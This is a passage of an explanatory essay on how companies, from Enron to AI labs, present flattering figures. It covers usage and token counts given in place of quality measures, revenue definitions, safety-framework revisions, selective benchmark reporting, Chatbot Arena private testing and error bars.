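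A company can deliver 59 percent more energy while losing money on all of it. The total value of its contracts leaves out the cost of fulfilling them, and a large number of transactions may earn very little. A shareholder needed the profit and cash flow of each of the four businesses to judge them. The only profit figure in the passages that Brennan and Merkl-Davies reprint is the unaudited "record" of $1.3 billion.

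The managers also rejected the comparison that might have raised doubts. They wrote that Enron's performance "cannot be compared to a traditional energy peer group", and in the next sentence placed it among the top tier of the world's corporations, a comparison too broad for anyone to test.

Merkl-Davies and Brennan believe the managers set out to manipulate readers. They cite a finding by Deloitte Consulting that Enron's communications became vaguer as its finances got worse. But knowing that Enron collapsed makes it easy to see deceit in the letter. Honest companies report volumes too, and a new business such as broadband may have little else to measure. Leaving out profit figures is more suspicious for wholesale energy, which was Enron's largest business and had plenty of results to report. An AI company's announcement of users and tokens can also leave out profit figures.

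### Spin or useful information?

All seven strategies have innocent uses. A company may lead with its best product because most customers want to hear about it. It may publish an adjusted profit because a one-off lawsuit distorted the official figure, or blame a recession because one did hurt its results. On this view, managers use their discretion to give investors information that the accounts can't convey, and have little reason to exaggerate because investors would detect it and trust them less.

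Merkl-Davies and Brennan found that researchers usually began by assuming either that managers were informing investors or that they were misleading them. American researchers tended to make the first assumption, and researchers elsewhere the second. Researchers could effectively tell the two apart in only eight of the studies reviewed. Three kinds of evidence help to distinguish them.

**Current results.** If managers use flattering language most when results are poor, they are probably trying to hide something. The British chairmen in the table claimed credit and shifted blame in good years as well as bad, so their bias looks more like a habit than a response to poor results.

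If optimistic language is useful information, better results should follow it. Merkl-Davies and Brennan describe a study of 23,400 American press releases that found this pattern. *Impression management in financial and sustainability reporting*, a review of 92 articles by Ramassa, Bonollo and Ferrari (2026), reports conflicting findings from more recent studies. Huang and colleagues found in 2014 that when a press release was more upbeat than the company's finances could explain, worse results tended to follow. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that unusual tone in annual reports helped predict earnings and cash flow at companies where large institutions owned much of the stock. These findings could both be right if managers write more honestly when powerful shareholders are monitoring them.

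A rise in the share price shows only that investors believed the company. If the information was sound, the rise should last. In Huang and colleagues' study, prices rose after an upbeat release but fell back over the following quarters, so investors had been temporarily misled. Experiments suggest that expertise helps people see past a flattering presentation. When a company announced its own flattering version of profit, MBA students overvalued the company, but professional analysts did not.

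Merkl-Davies and Brennan concluded that the case for impression management was strongest for comparisons, choice of earnings number, and credit and blame, and weak for hard-to-read text and persuasive language. They suggest this is because managers think investors care most about earnings, and so have the most to gain from presenting that number favorably, and because much of the research on comparisons and earnings numbers used press releases, which reach investors sooner than annual reports do. Both reasons probably apply to AI launches, where a few headline scores get most of the attention. A reader with limited time is therefore better off checking the numbers and comparisons in a launch post before its adjectives.

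One study compared 41 companies that were about to sell new shares with 41 similar companies that were not. Before the sale, the first group published far more optimistic statements, and afterwards it became more neutral in tone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share sales in late 2026, which is a reason to read their statements from those months with extra care.

Nobody seems to have run the second test on AI launch posts, though it would be fairly simple. Researchers could score each post's tone, then check whether more enthusiastic posts were followed by better or worse results in independent tests and customers' error records. They would have to control for the model's scores at launch, because a better model justifies more enthusiasm.

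### Does bad news make for hard reading?

Researchers have studied readability more than any other strategy, partly because a computer can measure it. A common measure is the Flesch score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On the Flesch reading ease scale, a higher score means easier text, and 60 to 70 is about right for most readers. Brennan and Merkl-Davies give two British examples from 2002. The housebuilder Barratt announced record profits in two sentences with 37 words and 52 syllables, which score 69. Alumasc, a manufacturer, explained a disappointing profit in two sentences with 51 words and 98 syllables, which score 18. The gap fits the suspicion that companies make bad news harder to read, but Alumasc's technical terms, such as "high-pressure technology" and "gravity diecasting", would have lowered its score in a good year too.

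Larger studies have had mixed results on whether companies that perform worse write reports that are harder to read. Li examined 55,719 annual reports from American companies and found that those with lower earnings were harder to read. Among profitable companies, profits also lasted longer at those with easier reports. Li's explanation is that bad news is harder for investors to find in difficult text, so the share price reflects less of it. Rutherford studied 64 British companies and found no link between readability and performance. Of eleven studies that Merkl-Davies and Brennan compare, five found that worse performers wrote harder text and six did not. In a twelfth, Merkl-Davies found a link that disappeared when she accounted for company size.

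The difference in sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With 64 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance, while 0.01 would be enough with 55,719 independent reports. Li's sample contains many reports from the same companies, so it is less informative than its size suggests, but it could still detect an effect far too small for Rutherford to find. If the true correlation were 0.05, for example, a study of 64 companies would miss it more than nine times in ten. The two also studied different documents under different rules, so the effect may exist in one country and not the other.

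Readability is a poor way to judge a single document. An effect that shows up only across thousands of reports can't establish whether a company is hiding something in one difficult system card, especially as system cards are technical by nature. Comparing the passages on good and bad results within the same card would be fairer, but those passages could still differ in difficulty because they cover different subjects. In a study of 120 British chairmen's statements, the subject of a passage explained changes in difficulty better than the company's performance did.

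Short text can also be a warning sign. Ramassa and colleagues describe a study of Hong Kong companies that wrote almost nothing alongside their accounts. These companies were performing poorly, and their results got worse the following year.

### Adopting a policy without practising it

In symbolic management, a form of impression management, an organisation appears to follow a policy that the public expects but does not put it into practice. Brennan and Merkl-Davies mention companies that claim to be equal opportunities employers when the opposite is true. After a scandal, a company may replace an executive or set up a watchdog so that the public treats the problem as solved. An AI company would be doing the same if it created a safety committee and then ignored its advice.

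Ramassa and colleagues cite a study of the world's 500 largest companies between 2003 and 2013. Those that voluntarily published social responsibility reports were more likely to misbehave both before and after publishing them. A company caught doing wrong may sincerely decide to report more, which would explain the link to earlier misconduct. The later misconduct is harder to reconcile with a real change, unless these companies attracted more scrutiny.

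Safety frameworks are an obvious place to look for symbolic management in AI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these documents with what the companies told readers about each revision. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered how a commitment would bind the company, for example by raising a threshold or turning "must" into "may".

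For 64 percent of the material changes, a reader of the company's own account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30 percent if mentioning the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, is enough. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings.

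Zhu considers an innocent explanation called structural secrecy. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the idea to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite signs of danger. In a large organisation of specialists, nobody sees all the small departures from the rules. Similarly, the person who lists the changes to a safety framework may not know about all of them. But structural secrecy should produce random gaps, with strengthenings left out as often as weakenings. Zhu found that weakenings were left out more often in seven of the eight revisions that allowed the comparison, which fits symbolic management better.

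Someone summarising a new document naturally describes what is in it and may forget what was removed. This would also leave removals unmentioned more often than additions, even if the writer had no wish to mislead.

There are also reasons to doubt the coding. Zhu was the only human coder, and a Claude model did the first pass, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, the rules counted it as a weakening, which raises the share of weakenings. Some companies also do much better than average. Anthropic's marked-up comparisons, for instance, let a patient reader find every change since version 2.2 of its policy. The study covers only the wording of the promises, so it can't show whether companies keep them.

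### Why a text rarely reveals intent

The same sentence can come from a manager who wants to deceive, one who is overconfident, or one who is honestly trying to work out what happened. Ramassa and colleagues describe a study of 93 British chairmen's statements, in which chairmen reporting poor results used more complicated sentences and more words about causes and understanding. The researchers who ran the study thought these chairmen were trying to make sense of a bad year, though a readability researcher might have called the same pattern obfuscation.

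A launch post has several authors. An engineer may describe a weakness accurately, a lawyer may soften the wording, and a designer may move the paragraph to the last page. The result could look like a plan to hide the weakness even if nobody intended to hide it. Merkl-Davies and Brennan note that it is often unclear who writes corporate reports, and that companies may hire outside agencies to write them.

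Researchers' assumptions also affect what they see. Much of the theory behind this work is based on the assumption that managers act out of self-interest, and researchers who start from it will tend to take any cheerful passage as evidence for it. Brennan and Merkl-Davies (2022), in *Discretionary Accounting Narratives in Contemporary Corporate Reporting*, relay the objection that this assumption is too cynical, and that teaching it to managers may even make it come true.

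Gloomy passages can be just as calculated. In the 1990s, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft gave financial analysts a bleak presentation about the company's future. Afterwards, one analyst told them, "Congratulations. You guys scared the hell out of people," and they gave each other a high five. Low expectations are easier to beat. Ramassa and colleagues report that American managers also sounded more pessimistic before their companies bought back shares, when a lower share price would save money. So an AI company's warnings about its own models are not proof of either candour or marketing.

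The best evidence of intent usually comes from outside the text. Two early studies found that managers who wrote flattering letters to shareholders then sold their own shares, as they would if they knew the good impression wouldn't last. In 2025, Sextroh and Wutzler compared managers speaking on the same earnings call. Those who were selling shares, particularly finance chiefs, sounded more optimistic about the company than those who weren't. Only the trading records showed which managers had a reason to exaggerate.

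## Usage figures given in place of quality figures

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, its AI agent. An agent carries out tasks of many steps for a user, such as repairing a program or compiling a report. By the end of September the announced figure was 35 million, but OpenAI had changed what it counted in between. OpenAI gave no success rate with either figure.

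### Counting Codex users

The June figure, in OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), covered Codex alone. In July OpenAI folded the Codex app into its ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. From then on it counted Codex and ChatGPT Work users together. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the combined figure passed 8 million weekly users within days. 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives a combined figure of more than 35 million for late September.

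Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this growth came from Codex. Codex may still have had 5 million users in September, with ChatGPT Work bringing in the other 30 million, or it may have grown sevenfold, if everyone who used ChatGPT Work also used Codex. OpenAI had a good reason to combine the counts, since the two products now shared an app and a weekly usage allowance, but it could easily have given the Codex number as well.

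OpenAI didn't define a weekly user in the June announcement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use by OpenAI's staff and customers, counts anyone who used the product at least once in the period as active. On that definition, someone who tries Codex on Monday, gets a broken spreadsheet and gives up is a weekly user. Much of the study uses a 28-day window, which includes more occasional users than a week does, so those counts can't be compared directly with weekly ones.

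Lower prices and wider access can also raise usage figures. OpenAI measured its growth of "more than 6x" from the launch of the Codex desktop app in February. A chart in the study by Johnston and colleagues shows that people on the Free and Go plans got access at the same launch. Some of the growth therefore came from letting more people in. In July OpenAI temporarily lifted a five-hour usage cap for subscribers and reset everyone's limits, and Sam Altman announced that use of its agents had grown 2.5 times in a week. Hours after OpenAI passed 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised the weekly limits on Claude Code, its own coding agent, by 50 percent. Any rise in Claude Code's use that month would be just as hard to interpret.

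OpenAI had also released a new model, GPT-5.6, on 9 July, and many people probably came because it was better. The user count doesn't show how many came for that reason and how many came because the limits were gone.

### Tokens, staff, code and hours

Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies count them because they charge for them. In May 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that Google was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. A token count measures how much work a model did, regardless of the quality of the result. A rambling answer adds more to the total than a short correct one. In July OpenAI had to fix Codex because, at its highest reasoning setting, it assigned several agents to a job too readily. Before the fix, this fault would have raised the token count.

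Usage figures can differ widely depending on how a company averages tokens. Johnston and colleagues found that, among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced 88.3 percent of the combined Codex and ChatGPT tokens, but the average engineer's Codex share was only 26.8 percent. Suppose nine engineers each generate 100 tokens in ChatGPT and another generates 10,000 in Codex. The average engineer's Codex share is 10 percent, but Codex accounts for 92 percent of the total. Both figures are correct, so a company can quote the total to show a wholesale shift to agents, and a sceptic can quote the average to dispute it.

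OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex generated 64 percent of its business customers' tokens in June, which OpenAI took as a sign of "more substantive, delegated work". But only 17.3 percent of business users had used Codex in the 28 days that Johnston and colleagues examined. Agents produce many tokens per task, so a minority of users can account for most of the total whether or not their work is substantive. OpenAI also calls the tenth of companies that use AI most "frontier firms", so a firm could qualify even if its agents made no progress all month.

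The word "output" adds to the confusion. Johnston and colleagues write that "output has grown rapidly" at OpenAI, citing the median legal employee, who generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's legal staff probably didn't do 13 times as much legal work. The researchers attribute the growth in tokens to several causes, including the move from chatting to agents.

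The share of staff who use a tool depends heavily on the employer. In *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, Constantin (2026) reports that the share rose from roughly 40 to 98 percent, and stresses that every number comes from OpenAI. OpenAI sets no usage limits for its staff and promoted Codex through training sessions and other efforts. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens rose from about 20 to 75 percent within a month in the spring. Better tools may explain part of that jump, but few tools improve so much in a month. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents and not a typical company.

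Google popularised another figure, the share of code written by AI. In October 2024 Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Saying that engineers accepted the code is a modest claim about its quality, but Pichai did not say how much they changed before accepting it or rewrote later. Length also distorts the figure. If a programmer writes 100 lines and an AI adds 900 lines of routine tests, AI has written 90 percent of the code. If the AI needs 1,900 lines for the same tests, its share rises to 95 percent, although the code is worse.

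Running time is a newer measure that arrived with agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, restated this as three days of research output. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that the figure measures how long agents run, not discoveries or successful experiments. The objection is right, because an agent that takes twice as long over the same job doubles its running time, and time spent stuck on a bug counts too. The earlier study of Codex also counted pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time.

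### Missing from the June report and the staff study

The June announcement came with a longer report on how office workers use Codex, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026). The report gives no success rate, error rate, or estimate of how much work people had to redo. Its evidence of time saved is anecdotal. A mathematics professor estimates that Codex saves him four to five hours a week on course administration, and a company that collects records of public meetings finished in minutes jobs that used to take days or weeks. The announcement also credits Codex with helping people to "produce high-quality deliverables", but gives no figure for quality.

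The main text of the study by Johnston and colleagues omits the same figures, though it is far more careful about definitions. The accuracy figures it gives are for the software that sorted users by occupation. That software put over 90 percent of engineers in the developer group.

One result in the study could easily be mistaken for a quality figure. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users sent Codex at least one task that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 percent. An automated classifier estimated those hours from the text of the request, so they measure how much work people asked for, not how much Codex completed. The increase is still some evidence of quality, because people who had failed with small tasks would be unlikely to move on to large ones. But it could also come from new users who had read that agents can now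 do a day's work.

OpenAI also published two figures in June for how many people run several tasks at once. In the report, roughly half of users did so "at some point during the day", while in the study, about two thirds of outside users never did so in a whole week. The figures may be compatible, because Johnston and colleagues ignored overlaps shorter than 30 seconds, and people who open Codex on any given day are heavier users, on average, than those who open it in a given week. But the report doesn't define running several tasks at once, so nobody can check whether the figures agree.

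OpenAI may not have had a success rate to publish. Johnston and colleagues set out to learn who uses agents and for what. To protect privacy, they analysed customers' requests with automated tools, and it is hard to tell from a request alone whether the finished contract or forecast was right. But by September OpenAI had success rates for its own researchers going back to January, so at least some of the underlying data existed in June.

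OpenAI understood the difference between activity and results, since in the June report it advised public agencies to judge AI by outcomes such as shorter waiting times and fewer forms. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of active users to become less informative as agents spread. But most of the replacements they suggest, such as running time and the number of agents working at once, also measure usage.

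### More use and more failures

When use grows quickly, a product can become less reliable and still look like a triumph. Suppose this happens to Aldra, the invented model, between spring and autumn:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 10 million | 20 million |
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Successful tasks | 9 million | 16 million |
| **Failed tasks** | **1 million** | **4 million** |

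Aldra's maker can truthfully announce that use has doubled and that Aldra now completes 78 percent more tasks successfully, even though failures have quadrupled. To keep failures at one million while use doubled, the company would have had to raise the success rate to 95 percent.

Whether users as a group are better off depends on how much harm a failure does. They have 7 million more successes and 3 million more failures, so they gain as long as a failure does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good. A bad restaurant suggestion wastes an evening at most, but a wrong number in a tax return can easily cost more than a right one saves.

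Failures can also raise the usage figure directly, because people try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success and users keep going until the job is done, one finished job takes 1 ÷ (success rate) attempts on average. Ten million finished jobs then take 11.1 million requests at a 90 percent success rate and 12.5 million at 80 percent, so the drop in quality alone raises usage by an eighth. In practice, a model that fails a task once will often fail it again in the same way, which adds more requests until the user gives up.

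The usual usage counts don't distinguish a retry from a new job. Johnston and colleagues found that people tend to open a session with their largest request and follow it with smaller refinements. A refinement may be a new idea or a complaint that the first attempt was wrong. Johnston and colleagues also cite a collection of real sessions with coding agents in which users did a lot of correcting.

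### What heavy use does show

Heavy use shows demand. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. The inference is stronger when people pay for the product and could switch to a rival, and weaker when the product is free or an employer requires it. A company could easily strengthen the inference by publishing how many of its June users were still active in September.

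Usage is weakest as evidence of quality where users can't see the mistakes. A programmer quickly finds out that a program crashes, but may not notice a security hole for years. Lawyers might each ask Aldra for 20 contract summaries and carefully check only one. If one summary in ten contains a serious mistake, each lawyer receives two bad summaries on average, but 90 percent of the lawyers find no mistake. Those lawyers will keep using Aldra and recommend it to colleagues. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a small real case, in which a manual audit of a paper drafted by Codex found a number of errors.

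People also keep using tools they don't trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of programmers, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, but only 29 percent trusted them. Two thirds complained of answers that were almost right. Models have improved a great deal since then, and trust may have recovered, but a usage figure from that year would not have shown the complaints.

### Revenue has definitions too

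Payments are better evidence of quality than visits, but revenue figures still depend on how revenue is defined. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* put it at about $50 billion. People who knew the figures said the higher number counted sales through partners in full.

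If a bank buys $100 worth of an AI company's models through a cloud provider that keeps $30, the AI company can count either the full $100 or the $70 it receives as revenue. In OpenAI's case, this choice made the headline revenue figure 40 percent larger with the same customers.

There may have been an honest reason for giving the larger number. Anthropic counts partner sales in full, so anyone comparing the two companies needed OpenAI's figure on the same basis. The problem was that the number then circulated without its definition. Under American guidance on performance metrics, companies should publish the two together. The same applies to user counts and to the volumes that Enron reported in place of profits.

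### Reports that include success rates

Some companies have published quality figures next to their usage figures. In its September report on its own researchers, OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks people gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI added that figures on how much code a team produces are easy to gather but hard to interpret, while success rates could be more useful but are "complex to develop and validate".

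The charts left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier labels 50 as successes, 20 as failures and 30 as unclear, the published success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. Leaving out unclear cases is reasonable, but readers need to know how many there were. OpenAI also disclosed that a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Counting those as unassisted successes would have overstated what the agents could do on their own.

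In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported how often agents finished tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. By type of work, success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The follow-up also included a usage figure. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

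These numbers are far more useful to a manager than the figure of 3.1 agent workdays. She could let agents watch her training runs and keep a programmer on the serving code. The overall success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of tasks. If an organisation gives its agents only those two kinds of work, and monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall rate is 36 percent. If monitoring grows to half, the rate rises to 52 percent, even though the agents are no better at either task. OpenAI had noted in September that its researchers were handing over much more monitoring than in January, so part of the rise from 23 to 46 percent may have come from a change in the mix of tasks. A table of success rates by type of task for both months would show how much.

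Readers can also be too harsh. The summary attached to Udinmwen's article says that agents "fail 75%" of the serving-code tasks. If success there also means finishing without help, the 75 percent includes tasks that an agent completed after a researcher corrected it.

Google DeepMind gave a similarly mixed account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, though anyone who had heard only that AI wrote most of the code would probably have expected one. The 88 percent figure also doesn't measure how often the AI failed, since steering can mean anything from a one-line instruction to an hour of repairs.

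The following month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, since AI may be doing a large share of the work while the remaining work gets harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster, so a count of launches, like a count of users, measures activity rather than quality.

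One demanding test of code quality is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark based on this test. Experienced open-source maintainers wrote detailed criteria for each task, and a change scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking. The best model at the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

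Changes that pass the blocking criteria earn points on a weighted list, so a score of 45.5 percent could mean that half the changes passed with an average of 91 percent, not that maintainers would merge 45.5 percent of them. Scores also depend on the benchmark's standard. On the previous version, with smaller tasks and looser criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 47.5 percent. On the new one Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3 percent, and the gap between the two models grew from 7 points to 19. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has an interest in how buyers judge such tools. In its announcement, it nonetheless describes this kind of software engineering as "far from solved", and blames models that misread what users want and overlook the later consequences of a change.

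## How capability scores are selected

A benchmark score is better evidence of quality than a user count, but companies also choose which scores to publish. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as Cognition's test of whether maintainers would accept a code change. Before announcing a score, a company decides what to test, how to run the test and which result to publish, and each of these decisions can change the score even when it is sensible.

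### From test to headline

A company that wants a headline score chooses which benchmark to report, and there are so many that several companies can each rank first on a different one. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said it believed this was the best model in the world for scientists. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to record scores on two science benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also ranked Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, but ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, and second on its overall index.

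The company must also decide which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos. According to LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, the launch table for version 5 in June gave the Mythos score on tests that triggered Fable's safeguards, including 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable scored 84.3 percent on that test because its safeguards intervened in a fifth of its attempts and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed the task. Most customers could use only the lower-scoring version. Anthropic did disclose the difference in its system card, which reported the two versions separately, as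 Agentpedia notes.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's ranking in outside tests depended on how testers handled its refusals. Fable ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, but it dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

A coding test also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for one popular coding benchmark in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model could therefore score differently in January and March without having changed. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones it has validated on its own systems. A model that scores 80 percent on those could score anywhere from 77.4 to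 80.6 percent on the full set.

The computing budget can matter more than any of this, because users can now set how long many models reason before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3 percent right at low effort and 91.7 percent at maximum effort, where it used about 200 times as many reasoning tokens. A company that publishes the higher score should also say how many reasoning tokens the model used.

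The company also chooses which competing models to include in the chart. It can choose a weak competitor, as firms do in their share-price graphs, or a strong one on a test that favours its own model. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and reported a lead of 5.5 points at 5 percent of the cost. It added that Fable's results excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

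The chart's axis also affects how large a lead looks. If Aldra scores 71 and its rival 68, an axis that starts at 65 makes Aldra's bar twice as tall as its rival's. This can be a reasonable way to show small differences. Kelly and colleagues start one of their own charts at 70 percent and say so in the caption.

A company that tests a model on four benchmarks with three prompts and two computing budgets has 24 scores to choose from, and readers can rarely tell how it chose. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5 percent of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, the third parties' records contained 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents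 that never reached the database. The settings probably matter, because when several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

### How much of a score is luck

Suppose Aldra answers 500 questions and gets 80 percent right. On another 500 questions of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

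√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions, so Aldra's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. An error bar usually extends about two standard errors in each direction. That puts Aldra's true success rate between roughly 76.5 and 83.5 percent, so a rival that scores 82 percent may be no better.

The formula fails for perfect scores because it gives an error of zero. If a model passes 100 tasks out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Kelly and colleagues used a better method for these cases. Many of their models solved at least one version of each of the 136 tasks, and the error bar for that result runs from 97.3 to 100 percent.

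An ordinary error bar is calculated as if the company published the only score it had. Suppose the company instead trains ten equally good variants of Aldra, tests each on a separate set of 500 questions, and publishes the best score. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect to announce about 82.8 percent for a model whose true rate is 80 percent.

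| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

In practice, all ten variants would answer the same 500 questions, which reduces the gain from picking the best one. Easy questions would raise all ten scores together, so a variant can get ahead only through luck that the others don't share. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of *r*, the expected gain is 1.54 × √(1 − *r*) standard errors. The gain halves to 1.4 points at a correlation of 0.75 and disappears if all ten variants get exactly the same questions right.

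Real variants also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If ability and luck vary equally among the variants, the winner should keep about half of its lead over the average on new questions. A company can get an unbiased score for its best variant by choosing it on one set of questions and testing it on another.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52 percent.

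In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for models companies were testing under false names. They found 27 private variants from Meta just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when variants on a separate image leaderboard were included. A company could see how each variant scored, withdraw the weaker ones and publish the best. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants released one model publicly, which took second place.

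To see how much scores could differ by chance alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the error bars of the identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since each copy had a margin of about 20 points and the gap was only 17. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company allowed to publish only the higher score still moves up four places by chance.

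The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in their summary that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in the body of the paper they report that 20 variants add about 50. LMArena objected that the simulated numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive.

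LMArena's estimate looks about right for the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should gain about 14 points. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would gain about 22 points. A gain of that size could change a model's rank, but it is far below 100 points.

If the variants differ, however, a company can gain much more. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winner may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions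 graded by a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how people vote.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

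Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model's pre-release score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired. But it still lets a company test several variants in private and gives the results only to that company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently. New votes gradually correct a lucky score, but readers still don't learn how many variants the company discarded.

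### At least once or every time

A company can also raise a score by giving the model several tries and counting any success as a pass. If Aldra succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five tries works is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent. The chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. The higher figure measures what Aldra can do at its best, and the lower one measures what a user can count on.

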